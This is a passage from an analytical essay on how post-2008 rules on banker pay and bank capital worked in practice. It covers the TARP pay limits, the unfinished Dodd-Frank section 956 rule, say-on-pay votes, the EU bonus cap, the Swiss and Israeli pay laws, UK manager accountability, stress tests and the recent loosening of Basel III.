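Banks could escape the pay limits by repaying the government. Ten large ones, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, repaid their TARP money in June 2009, which freed them from the general limits. Bank of America, which was looking for a new chief executive and feared that the limits would put candidates off, repaid $45 billion in December, and Citigroup left Feinberg's jurisdiction the same month. The limits gave banks a reason to raise private capital and return public money sooner. This helped taxpayers, but early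 repayment also meant that the limits on pay at the biggest banks lasted only months.

Even the companies that stayed could pay a great deal. According to SIGTARP (2013), the Special Master could not rein in excessive pay between 2009 and 2011 because his most important goal was to get the companies to repay. He approved packages worth $5 million or more for 49 people. ThinkAdvisor's *Exec bonuses under TARP take fire* (2013) reported that in 2012 his successor, Patricia Geoghegan, approved at least $3 million each for 54% of the 69 top employees at AIG, General Motors and Ally Financial. Geoghegan answered that average pay for AIG's top 25 was at the 48th percentile for similar jobs elsewhere. Her figure is consistent with the inspector general's complaint, because an official who must keep a company competitive will end up approving roughly what competitors pay, and competitors' pay was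 part of what had made people angry.

These limits were in force, covered the right firms and reduced some people's pay. They fail the fourth test because Congress tied them to the bailout money rather than to banking.

### The rule that six agencies never finished

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act was supposed to be the permanent limit. It requires six federal agencies to write joint rules for financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The rules must ban incentive pay that encourages "inappropriate risks", either because it is excessive or because it could lead to a material loss, and require firms to disclose their pay arrangements to regulators. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the regulators of national banks, insured deposits, credit unions and government-backed housing lenders. Congress gave them nine months, until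 April 21, 2011.

The agencies have proposed a rule three times. The first draft, in 2011, drew more than 10,000 comments, and the agencies then decided to rewrite it, according to BankRegBlog (2024). The 2016 draft was stricter. A bank with at least $250 billion in assets would have had to hold back at least 60% of a senior executive's bonus for four years or more, and could have reduced that portion if losses came to light. The bonus could not have exceeded 125% of a target set in advance, but the draft did not limit the target, so a bank that wanted to pay more could have set a higher one. The agencies had not finished the rule when the administration changed in 2017, and a reported attempt in 2019 also failed.

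In May 2024 three agencies, soon joined by a fourth, proposed the 2016 text again, unchanged. The Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, had said that March, "I would like to understand the problem we're solving". The SEC said it planned a rule but first had to update its economic analysis. Martin Gruenberg, who chaired the agency that insures deposits, conceded that the proposal could not advance until all six agencies had signed on, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Some banking agencies seek to once again place restrictions on incentive compensation* (2024). The four did not plan to publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until then, according to The Advisors' Blog's *Commissioner Lizárraga Weighs in on Delayed Section 956 Rulemaking* (2024).

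This problem arises because the statute requires the six agencies to prescribe the rule "jointly", so any one of them can stop the other five by doing nothing. Ho (2024), in *Business Group*, reported that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, relied on that word in June 2024 when it told the four agencies that proposing a rule without the Fed and the SEC broke the law.

Thomson Reuters' *SEC Waiting for the Fed* attributes the delay to strong opposition from banks. *Bank Regulation* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, emphasises disagreement among the regulators, some of whom want broad principles and others specific, stringent requirements. These explanations can both be true, because an industry can block a joint rule by persuading the leaders of just one agency, and it can wait for an election to bring in leaders who are open to its view.

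GAO recommended in February 2025 that all six agencies finish the rule as soon as practicable, and all six agreed. That September, *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), on The Advisors' Blog, reported that the SEC had moved the rule to its long-term agenda. In December the SEC told GAO that it could not act alone and that it considered what it had done on the recommendation sufficient. In March 2026 the Fed had no progress to report, and the rule still did not exist. Section 956 therefore fails the first test, even though it has been law for sixteen years.

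It is less clear how much banks would have changed if the agencies had succeeded. Examiners already have informal guidelines on pay. Between 2017 and 2022 they reviewed executive pay at 15 of the 21 large banks that GAO studied, and raised ten concerns at eight of them. GAO also found that every pay package at eleven banks, including three that failed in 2023, had features to discourage risk, consistent with the guidelines. Incentives made up a median of 86% of executive pay at the failed banks and 83% at similar ones, so the failed banks structured pay much as the others did. That is a reason to ask, as Powell did, what problem the rule would solve. But if executives at nearly every bank earn most of their money from incentives, comparing banks cannot show whether a stricter rule would make all of them safer.

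### Shareholder votes and clawbacks

Dodd-Frank also gave shareholders a vote on executives' pay at least once every three years, known as say on pay. The rule has applied since 2011 to almost all listed companies, including the large banks, but the vote is only advisory. In 2012, 55% of Citigroup's voting shareholders opposed a package of about $15 million for Vikram Pandit, the chief executive. In 2022, more than two-thirds at JPMorgan Chase opposed a package that included a special award of about $50 million to Jamie Dimon. Dimon kept the award, though the board promised not to give him another. Such defeats are rare, since shareholders at most companies approve pay by large majorities.

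Shareholders are also unlikely to want the limit that the public wanted. They get the bank's profits, while creditors or taxpayers bear part of its losses if it collapses. In some economic models, shareholders choose pay that encourages risk because the government will cover part of the losses. Shareholders can use a vote to restrain pay that is too high for the bank's results, but the vote gives them no reason to object to pay that rewards profitable gambling.

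In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting about 81% of public companies from these votes. The exemption would cover companies with less than $2 billion in public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold, and newly listed companies of any size for at least five years. The companies still covered would have about 93.5% of the total public float (Morrison Foerster, *Morrison & Foerster Discuss SEC Proposal Scaling Back Executive Compensation Disclosure*, 2026), so the giant banks would still hold votes. Kesner and Weinstein (*Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes*, 2026) expect that investors at exempt companies may return to the pre-2010 practice of voting against the directors who set pay. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, questioned whether Congress had given the SEC the power to make such a large change.

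The SEC had not adopted the proposal when it made another in mid-November 2026. The new one would cut the number of executives whose pay most companies must disclose from five or more to two, and would simplify the comparison of pay with performance that Dodd-Frank requires (SEC 2026). Morrison Foerster advised clients in *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) that companies must follow the existing rules for now. Say on pay passes the first two tests and has so far lasted. It does poorly on the third, because a board that loses the vote can still pay the money.

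Clawbacks, which take back bonuses that executives have received, came much later. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to make listed companies adopt them. The SEC finished its rule in October 2022, and companies had until December 2023, more than thirteen years after the act, to adopt a policy. A company that corrects a material error in its accounts must recover any bonus money that executives received in the previous three years because of the error, even if nobody was at fault.

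This rule covers few cases because it applies only when a bank has to correct an accounting error. If a bank reports its profits correctly, pays bonuses on them and two years later loses heavily on the loans that produced them, it has no error to correct and the executives keep their bonuses. Much of what angered people in 2008 was of this kind. British rules go further, requiring banks to be able to cancel unpaid bonuses and reclaim paid ones if misconduct or serious losses come to light.

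### How the EU bonus cap worked

The European Parliament demanded a cap on bonuses despite opposition from banks and the British government, and voted for it in April 2013. From 2014, EU law limited the variable pay of a bank's senior managers and other "material risk takers", such as traders who could commit large sums, to 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. The law set no maximum in euros for fixed or variable pay.

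Suppose a banker has €1 million in fixed pay and can earn a bonus of up to €3 million. The maximum bonus is 300% of fixed pay, so the contract becomes illegal. The bank can cut the bonus and leave fixed pay unchanged, which costs the banker €1 million or €2 million in a good year. It can also keep the total at €4 million by turning some of the bonus into fixed pay. The last column of the table assumes that the bank must hold back 60% of the bonus for several years.

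| Arrangement (millions of euros) | Fixed pay | Maximum bonus | Pay in a good year | Pay with no bonus | Bonus held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 100% cap, fixed pay unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 200% cap, fixed pay unchanged | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 100% cap, total unchanged | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
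| 200% cap, total unchanged | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 1.60 |

If the bank keeps total pay in a good year unchanged, the banker does at least as well as before, because pay in a bad year rises by a third or doubles and the bank can cancel less of the banker's pay later. A risky bet that succeeds earns a smaller bonus, which should discourage gambling, but one that fails also costs the banker less.

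In 2013 Kevin Murphy, an economist at the University of Southern California, predicted that the cap would backfire in roughly this way. He expected banks to raise fixed pay, lose talented people to competitors not subject to the cap, and become less able to punish failure. As a result, he thought, bankers would take more bad risks.

### What the cap did to pay

Murphy was right about fixed pay. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, collected the contracts of executive directors at EU banks from 2010 to 2016. They compared directors whose maximum bonuses in 2013 exceeded 250% of fixed pay, too high under even the most generous reading of the new law, with directors whose contracts already complied. Banks made the first group's contracts comply by raising fixed pay and lowering the maximum bonus, and the directors' expected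 total pay did not change significantly.

The study found no sign that the best executives left, perhaps because their banks had compensated them. But the sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest rise in departures.

The same pattern continued below board level. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022), a Bank of England paper, uses confidential data on material risk takers at six major British banks from 2014 to 2019. The 100% limit had little effect because most of these banks used the 200% limit, and about a third of the bankers had bonuses larger than their fixed pay. The 200% limit did have an effect. Among bankers whose bonuses had exceeded 175% of fixed pay, the ratio of bonus to fixed pay grew about 12 percentage points less the following year than among similar colleagues with ratios between 100% and 175%. Most of the difference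 came from fixed pay, which grew about 5% more for the bankers nearer the limit. Their total pay did not grow significantly more slowly.

Banks raised fixed pay mainly through "role-based allowances", regular payments that come with a job and stop when the person leaves it. The European Banking Authority objected in 2014 that many of these allowances were really bonuses, and banks redesigned them to meet its conditions for fixed pay. But only about 4% of the bankers in the British sample were near the 200% limit, so the extra fixed costs may have been small.

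What happened after Britain abolished the cap suggests that it had held pay down as well as changing how pay was labelled. The British government announced in September 2022, after Brexit, that it would remove the cap, and regulators did so on October 31, 2023. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) compares pay at British banks through 2024 and 2025 with pay at EU banks, which were still under the cap. Relative to the EU banks, total pay per top manager at British banks rose by about 18.7%. Variable pay rose by 32.1% and fixed pay fell by 15.4%, and the ratio of variable to fixed pay nearly doubled. Pay for other senior managers also rose, but by less.

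If the cap had changed only the form of pay, removing it should have moved money back into bonuses without raising the total. De Angelis and colleagues think the cap had held down pay at all the banks by weakening competition for staff, because a bank could not outbid a competitor with a large bonus unless it also guaranteed a high fixed salary. This could also explain why Sakalauskaite and Harris found no effect on total pay. They compared bankers near the limit with colleagues further from it, and that comparison would not show an effect if the cap had reduced competition for both groups. But only two years of data exist after the removal, and top managers may have used the change to award themselves more.

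Banks' old pay habits had survived nearly a decade under the rule. The ratio rose almost twice as much for top managers at British banks that had relied heavily on bonuses in 2013 as for those at other British banks. Barclays told its senior bankers that they could now earn bonuses of up to ten times their base salary. Not all bankers welcomed the change. De Angelis and colleagues quote a senior dealmaker at a European bank who said that "fixed allowances have been good to us".

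### What the cap did to risk

Murphy's prediction about risk is harder to judge. Colonnello and colleagues found that, as he had expected, banks with affected executives took more risk after 2014 and earned less for it. They suggest that executives with more guaranteed pay either worked less hard or worried less about losses. The affected banks also moved less closely with the rest of the banking system, which would make a collective failure less likely. But De Angelis and colleagues report that the 2023 version of this research, which compared EU with American banks, found increases in systemic risk and in the price of insuring the banks' debt. The years around 2014 are also a poor test, because EU banks were still recovering from the eurozone debt crisis while American regulators were tightening their own rules.

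Britain's removal of the cap gives a somewhat cleaner test. If the cap had made banks riskier, removing it should have made them safer, but it did not. De Angelis and colleagues found that the beta of British banks, which measures how strongly their shares move with the whole market, rose relative to EU banks by 15% to 22% of its average level. Their leverage also rose. Measures of the risk of extreme losses did not rise significantly, though the cost of insuring the banks' debt may have started to climb in early 2025. The researchers note that higher capital requirements and closer supervision may now prevent bankers from taking the most dangerous risks, however they are paid. Investors did not value British banks more highly after the change, although supporters of the repeal had argued it would help banks attract talent.

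Sakalauskaite and Harris describe a 2020 laboratory experiment by Harris and colleagues in which a bonus cap reduced excessive risk-taking. The effect was weaker when pay depended on beating other people rather than on one's own results. Bankers who compete for a share of a bonus pool are often in that situation.

The evidence supports Murphy on fixed pay, contradicts him on the loss of talent and leaves the effect on risk uncertain. The cap passes the first two tests, and it passes the third in Britain, where it clearly changed contracts. De Angelis and colleagues note that it was not binding for most banks elsewhere in the EU, which already paid smaller bonuses. Britain, where the cap affected bankers most, later abolished it, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 did not bring it back. The cap has lasted in the EU, where most banks had less reason to fight it.

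Rules on the timing of bonuses had side effects too. In 2016 British regulators made banks hold back senior employees' bonuses for five or seven years, up from a minimum of three. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that these employees' total pay rose more that year than unaffected colleagues' pay did, as if banks were compensating them for the wait. Banks had also been holding back more than the law required, though only by about 5% of bonuses on average, and they cut that extra portion nearly in half. The rule was still a binding limit, because bankers had money at risk for more years. In October 2025 the regulators shortened the wait to four years for the most senior managers.

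### Switzerland and Israel

In March 2013, 68% of Swiss voters approved a constitutional amendment against "rip-off" pay. Thomas Minder, who ran a small toothpaste and mouthwash company, had started the campaign and submitted the signatures by February 2008, seven months before Lehman failed. Like Levin, he was a policy entrepreneur, and his proposal was ready when the public became angry. UBS, the largest Swiss bank, needed a government rescue in October 2008. Two weeks before the vote, a planned payment of 72 million francs to the departing chairman of Novartis, a drug company, caused an outcry.

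From 2014 the shareholders of every listed Swiss company had a binding vote each year on the total pay of its directors and executives. The amendment also banned severance payments and some other rewards, with up to three years in prison for deliberate violations. It passes all four tests as a ban on those payments, though companies can partly get around it by paying departing executives not to join a competitor. It is a weak limit on the amount of pay, because shareholders almost always approve what the board proposes. In November 2013 only about 35% of Swiss voters supported a second initiative, which would have capped the highest salary in any company at twelve times the lowest.

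Israel did limit the amount. In 2016 its parliament, the Knesset, passed a law with no votes against it. The law stops banks, insurers and other financial companies from paying an executive more than 35 times what their lowest-paid worker costs them, even if that worker is a cleaner or guard employed by a contractor. If that worker costs a bank 80,000 shekels a year, no executive there can receive more than 2.8 million shekels (roughly $740,000 at the time). Pay above 2.5 million shekels also requires special approval and costs the company a tax deduction. Because the limit covers salary and bonus together, a bank cannot avoid it by relabelling one as the other. It can raise the limit only by paying its lowest-paid workers more.

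Colonnello and colleagues cite research by Abudy and others which found that the Israeli law helped reduce "rent extraction", meaning pay beyond what it takes to attract and keep an executive. The law covered the right firms, cut what some of them paid and outlasted the governments that fell in 2021 and 2022, so it is the only limit on the size of bankers' pay considered here that passes all four tests. Israel's large banks had come through 2008 without a rescue, and the public was angry mainly about inequality and the cost of living, which had brought hundreds of thousands of people into the streets in 2011. Israel therefore got a strict pay law without a bailout, while bailouts in other countries were not enough to produce one. However, the Israeli law does not restrict risk-taking, so a banker paid 2.8 million shekels can still make reckless loans.

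### Making bankers personally responsible

Britain also tried to hold senior bankers responsible for what happened under them. After the crisis, regulators had found it hard to punish executives who said they had not known what their staff were doing. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect in March 2016, each senior manager at a bank must have a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager if they can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had put the burden of proof on the manager, but the government dropped that provision before the regime began.

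Regulators have used these powers sparingly. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. In 2023 they fined the former chief information officer of TSB about £82,000 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. Parliament also made it a crime for a senior manager to take a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, punishable by up to seven years in prison, but prosecutors have not won a conviction.

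Managers who know that they will have to answer for a decision may check it more carefully, so a small number of fines does not prove that the regime failed. The regime is still in force and covers the right people. The government extended it to most other financial firms in 2019, though in 2025 it proposed to make the regime less burdensome. The regime has changed how banks assign and record responsibility, but it is much harder to establish whether it has changed their decisions. Sakalauskaite and Harris suggest that banks probably raised some senior managers' pay to compensate them for the added accountability.

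Criminal courts punished very few senior bankers for the crisis itself. A New York jury acquitted two managers of failed Bear Stearns funds in 2009. The best-known American conviction is of Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse, who was sentenced in 2013 to 30 months in prison for hiding losses on mortgage securities. Most of the large American cases ended in settlements paid by the banks, and so by their shareholders. Iceland appointed a special prosecutor after its three largest banks collapsed, and convicted more than two dozen bankers, including former chief executives.

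## Did it make banks take less risk?

Large American banks have more than twice as much capital, relative to the riskiness of their assets, as in early 2009. The capital rules are the strongest limits that followed the crisis, although hardly any voters asked for them. They help banks survive losses, which is different from taking fewer risks. Economists still disagree about how much safer the banks are. The final part of the international capital standards has never taken effect in the United States, and since 2025 regulators have been loosening the parts that did.

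### How capital absorbs a loss

Consider two banks with assets of 100 each. The first has borrowed 97 from depositors and other lenders, and its owners have provided the other 3 as capital. The second has borrowed 93 and has 7 of capital. Each then loses 4 on bad loans.

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 100 |
| Borrowed money | 97 | 93 |
| Capital | 3 | 7 |
| Leverage | 33 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
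| Capital after a loss of 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Return on capital if the bank instead earns 1 | 33% | 14% |

The first bank now owes 97 and owns only 96. It is insolvent, and its lenders or the taxpayer must bear the remaining 1 of the loss. The second bank survives, but with 3 of capital against 96 of assets it is about as weak as the first bank was at the start. Its lenders may refuse to renew their loans before it can rebuild its capital.

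Owners may still prefer less capital, because the same profit then gives them a much higher return on their money, and if the bank fails they cannot lose more than they put in. A capital requirement limits how much of its funding a bank may borrow. The second bank has lent or invested all of its 100, just as the first has, although bankers sometimes describe capital as money that a bank has to set aside.

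### Risk weights, surcharges and stress tests

The ratio of capital to total assets treats a government bond and a risky loan alike, so regulators' main measure weights each type of asset by its risk. In simplified form, American rules count Treasury bonds at 0%, most mortgages at 50% and ordinary business loans at 100%. Suppose the second bank owns 20 of Treasury bonds, 40 of mortgages and 40 of business loans. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 40 = 60, so its capital of 7 gives it a capital ratio of 7/60, or 11.7%, compared with 7% of total assets. The strictest version of the ratio counts only common equity tier 1 (CET1), which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits.

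A bank can raise this ratio without any new capital. If the second bank replaces 20 of business loans with Treasury bonds, its risk-weighted assets fall to 40 and its ratio rises to 17.5%. The bank is safer if the weights are right, but before 2008 some were badly wrong. Top-rated mortgage securities, for example, counted at only 20% of their value. Regulators therefore also set a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets, without risk weights.

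Every large American bank must hold CET1 equal to at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus buffers. A bank whose CET1 falls into the buffer range can keep operating but faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The eight banks whose failure would do the most damage, which regulators call global systemically important banks, must also meet a surcharge. The surcharge averages 2.7% and rises with a bank's size, its links to other firms and its reliance on short-term borrowing from markets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

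Another buffer depends on the annual stress test, which began as an emergency measure. In early 2009 investors could not tell which banks were solvent, so they assumed the worst. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, was then at the Treasury. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), he recalls that regulators estimated how much each of 19 large firms would lose in a recession deeper than forecasters expected, and published the results. Ten of the firms had to raise a total of $75 billion in capital, and nine raised their share from private sources within six months.

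Dodd-Frank made the stress test permanent. Since 2020 the Fed has used each bank's result to set its required capital buffer, which is the projected fall in its capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test and its dividends would lower it by another 0.5 points, its buffer is 3.5%. The buffer cannot be lower than 2.5%.

In the 2026 test's hypothetical scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 30% and share prices fell by 58%. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculated that the 32 banks it tested would lose nearly $708 billion and that their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, still far above the 4.5% minimum.

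### How much capital the banks have

The combined CET1 ratio of these banks rose from 5.2% at the start of 2009 to 12.3% at the end of 2015, according to quarterly Federal Reserve data. It was 12.8% at the end of 2025 and 12.4% in March 2026. Nearly all of the increase came in the first six years. The Federal Reserve (2015) reports that the large banks added more than $641 billion of common equity between early 2009 and the end of 2014.

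The series begins when losses had already consumed much of the banks' capital, so it exaggerates the improvement on normal times. Leverage gives a better comparison with the years before the crisis. The inquiry commission put Citigroup's leverage at 32 to 1 at the end of 2007, which means capital of about 3% of assets, so it resembled the first bank in the example. At the end of 2025 the 32 banks in the stress test had capital of 7.6% of assets, or leverage of about 13 to 1, so the average large bank now resembles the second. The two figures use slightly different definitions of capital, and Citigroup was one of the weaker banks, but the difference in leverage is too large for these factors to explain all of it.

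### Are the banks safer?

Regulators point to these ratios and the stress tests. Also, no large bank failed in the 2020 recession, although enormous government support for households and businesses prevented many loan losses. One reason to doubt this evidence is that official ratios looked good before 2008 too. Lehman Brothers reported a ratio of about 11%, on an older and looser measure of capital, days before it failed.

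In 2016 the economists Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, asked whether investors thought the banks had become safer. If a bank's leverage falls from 33:1 to 14:1, a 1% fall in the value of its assets wipes out 14% of its capital instead of 33%, so its share price should swing much less. Sarin and Summers looked at these swings, option prices, the cost of insuring banks' debt against default and several other market measures. They found little sign that large banks were safer than before the crisis, and some signs that they were riskier.

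Their explanation was that banks had become less valuable businesses, perhaps partly because of the new rules. If investors expected the second bank to earn little in future, its shares might be worth only 4, although its accounts show capital of 7. The bank would then struggle to raise new money after a loss, and its real protection would be closer to the first bank's.

Andrew Atkeson and colleagues offered another explanation in 2018. They argued that much of the value bank shares lost after the crisis had come from the expectation of government rescues. This expectation also affects default insurance, which is cheap if a bank is unlikely to fail or if investors expect the government to save its creditors. If investors stopped expecting rescues after 2008, insurance would cost more even for a bank that had become safer. Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu later estimated that expectations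 of a rescue had fallen sharply. This makes market prices weaker evidence of banks' risk, but it does not show that the banks are safe.

The market measures have since improved. The Federal Reserve's *Banking System Conditions* reports that insurance against default by the eight largest banks ended 2025 near its lowest price since 2015, although the price rose in March and April 2026. The market value of the banks' shares relative to their size is near a ten-year high, which the Fed attributes partly to strong stock markets. Default insurance was also very cheap in 2006, so calm markets are not good evidence that the banks are sound.

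In *The Bankers' New Clothes*, the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue that the debate over capital requirements starts from levels that are far too low. They want banks to fund 20% to 30% of their total assets with equity, without risk weights. That is two and a half to four times the share at large American banks. In their view, borrowing looks cheap to a bank mainly because interest is tax-deductible and the public bears part of the losses if the bank fails. They argue that replacing debt with equity would take some of these subsidies away from the bank's owners at little cost to society. As president of the Minneapolis Fed, Neel Kashkari, who had earlier run TARP, proposed a similar increase, to 23.5% of risk-weighted assets.

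Banks answer that higher requirements make loans more expensive and push lending towards firms that face no such rules. Fed staff partly agree. Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) write in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, a memo to the Board, that excessive requirements for traditional banking may have sped up its migration out of banks. Banks still bear some of the risk, because they increasingly lend to the private credit funds and other firms that have taken over this business, and several of those firms have defaulted. The migration is a reason to doubt that capital rules reduced risk in the financial system as much as they did in the banks, but it is also an argument for regulating the other lenders.

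The evidence supports the conclusion that a typical large bank would now remain solvent after a loss that would have destroyed it in 2007, and market prices do not contradict this. But market prices give much less support to the claim that a large bank could survive a crisis as bad as 2008 without public help.

### The fight over the last part of Basel III

The capital rules came largely from the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors from the main financial centres. Its standards have legal force only in countries that adopt them. The committee agreed most of the Basel III package in 2010, and American regulators adopted that part in 2013. The last part, agreed in December 2017, increases the capital banks need for trading and limits how far they can use their own models to estimate their risks.

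Barr, by then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, proposed an American version with two other agencies in July 2023. It would have raised the largest banks' requirements by 19%. Their trade associations responded with television advertisements, some during football broadcasts, warning that families and small businesses would pay more for loans. Chief executives repeated the warning to a Senate committee that December. The associations also complained that the agencies had relied on unpublished data, an argument that could later support a lawsuit.

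Roland (2026), in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, writes that opposition from banks, small businesses and nonprofits defeated the plan. This breadth mattered because politicians find it easier to help home buyers than to help JPMorgan Chase. Some of the criticism was reasonable. The plan set higher risk weights on mortgages with small down payments than the Basel standard required, and housing groups objected.

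In March 2024 Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, told Congress to expect broad and material changes to the 2023 plan. In September Barr outlined a weaker version that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by 9%, but the agencies never formally proposed it. After the presidential election Barr resigned as vice chair but stayed on the Board, and Michelle Bowman, a critic of the 2023 plan, replaced him as vice chair. On March 19, 2026, the agencies issued new proposals that formally rescinded the old one, as the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) notes with approval.

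The new version of Basel III would still raise the largest banks' requirements slightly, but regulators proposed it together with a lower surcharge and after proposing changes to the stress test. Aiken and colleagues estimate the combined effect on these banks' required CET1:

| Change | Effect on required CET1 |
|---|---|
| New version of Basel III | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge | −3.8% |
| Stress test: smaller projected losses from trading and operational failures | −4.3% |
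| Stress test: other changes | +1.9% |
| Total | −4.8% |

These are percentages of the requirement, not percentage points of the capital ratio, so a 4.8% cut would lower a 12% CET1 requirement to about 11.4%. Staff argue that the two biggest changes to trading and operational risk largely cancel out, because Basel III would require more capital for those risks and the stress test would require less.

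Barr cast the only vote against the proposals. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) counts more than 20 material departures from the Basel standard, all of which lower capital requirements. For example, the Basel standard lets banks use their own models of trading risk but sets a floor on the requirement with a common formula. The American proposal drops the floor and uses the formula as a ceiling, so an optimistic model could lower a bank's requirement but a pessimistic one could not raise it above the ceiling. Barr fears a "race to the bottom" between countries. The European Commission had already postponed its trading rules to 2027, largely because of the American delay.

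The proposed change to the surcharge is the clearest case of a retreat from a lesson of 2008. The Fed designed the surcharge so that short-term borrowing from markets would account for 20% of a bank's score, but the share turned out to be about 30% because banks relied on such borrowing more than the Fed had thought. The proposal would restore the 20%. Staff say this returns to the original intention, while Barr answers that the danger was larger than the Fed had realised. This kind of borrowing brought down Bear Stearns, and it grew from about 30% of the banks' risk-weighted assets in 2016 to 40% in 2024.

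The bank trade groups called the package an important step forward, and Senator Elizabeth Warren said it granted their every wish. Jeremy Kress, a former Fed lawyer, told Banking Dive that the estimates were "just an opening bid". He said banks would ask for more in their comments and then rearrange their assets to suit the final rule, so the actual reduction could be much larger. Powell defended the changes as normal maintenance, given that almost two decades had passed since the crisis.

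### Why the published figures differ

News reports give the March 2026 cut as either 4.8% or 6%. The 4.8% figure covers only CET1 and the risk-weighted rules. The 6% figure, which Barr puts at $60 billion, covers tier 1 capital, a slightly broader category, and includes a change to the leverage ratio that the Fed finalized in November 2025. The eight largest banking groups previously needed capital equal to 5% of their total exposures, and now need 3% plus half of one version of their surcharge.

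Barr (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, says that the leverage change cut requirements by an even larger amount, $219 billion, but this figure is for the banks that the groups own, not the groups as a whole. A bank can pass surplus capital up to its parent company, which must still meet its own requirements before giving the money to shareholders.

Estimates of how much the 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements vary even more. Banking Dive's 19% applies to the largest banks. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives 16%, the average for all the holding companies the proposal covered, including regional ones that faced smaller increases. The Congressional Research Service gives 9%, but Banking Dive and EconoTimes both give that figure for Barr's weaker 2024 plan, so it probably refers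 to that plan.

### How the banks changed the stress test

In December 2024 bank trade associations sued the Fed over the stress test. They argued that its results set legal requirements, so the Fed should publish its models and scenarios in draft and take comments, as agencies do for other rules. The argument is serious because a change to an unpublished formula could cost a bank billions of dollars. The Fed chose not to fight it. Bowman said the Board had promised more openness "in an effort to avoid litigation", according to regreport.info's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025).

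The Board adopted the changes by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028, the Fed will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two stress test results. The Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Fed has frozen existing buffers until 2027, so the 2026 test did not change any bank's requirement.

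Barr again voted no. He compares full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance, and cites the late 2010s, when some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts reduced projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks, but in an actual downturn they would have become too expensive to renew. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem. Barr also expects banks to object only to models that overstate their losses, so each round of comments would weaken the test a little. He would prefer to stop using the test to set requirements and to raise the fixed requirements to compensate. The Fed could then legally keep its models private.

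### Do the capital rules bind?

The main capital rules pass the first two tests because they are in force and cover the giant banks that received public money, with the strictest requirements for the largest. The last part of Basel III is still not in force nine years after regulators agreed on it, so it fails the first test. According to EconoTimes, Bowman testified to a House committee on December 1, 2026 that the Fed expected to finish both that part and the new surcharge shortly, but she gave no date. The old surcharge still applies in the meantime.

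The third test is harder to apply, because banks hold more capital than the rules require. They keep this margin so that a bad quarter does not stop their dividends, so it does not show that the limit is slack, as the 25 to 1 limit was in the earlier example. Their response to rule changes is better evidence. Banks' combined capital ratio rose from 11.7% in early 2022 to 13.2% at the end of 2024, while they faced the prospect of higher requirements. It fell to 12.4% by March 2026, when regulators were promising lower ones. After the 2026 stress test, the large banks paid out record sums to shareholders. High profits and growing loan books also affected these figures, but the pattern suggests that banks had been keeping capital they would rather have returned to shareholders, as does their long campaign against the 2023 proposal.

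On the fourth test, the main requirements have lasted through three changes of party in the White House. Regulators have loosened them, but even the full cut of 4.8% would reverse only a small part of the increase since 2009. Requirements could fall further, as Kress expects, and the public would find a slow series of small cuts harder to notice than a repeal.

### Did anger produce them?

Basel III, the toughest limit on banks, covers a subject that voters hardly followed. Central bankers negotiated it in Switzerland while the public was arguing about bonuses and bailouts. This is what one would expect if regulators' fear of another collapse produced the rules. It also fits poorly with Culpepper's theory that business usually wins when few people are watching. James's explanation, that regulators' own ideas and reputations determined how strict they were, fits the 2010 agreement better.

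Anger still helped in two ways. First, it helped to pass Dodd-Frank, which made stress tests a legal duty. The act also contained an amendment by Susan Collins, the Republican who broke with her party after the Goldman hearing, that stops regulators from setting large banks' capital requirements below those for banks generally. Officials at the agency that insures deposits had helped to write the amendment, so it was another proposal that specialists had ready when public anger gave the bill a chance. Second, anger made another bailout politically dangerous, which gave governments a strong reason to insist that banks' owners absorb the next losses.

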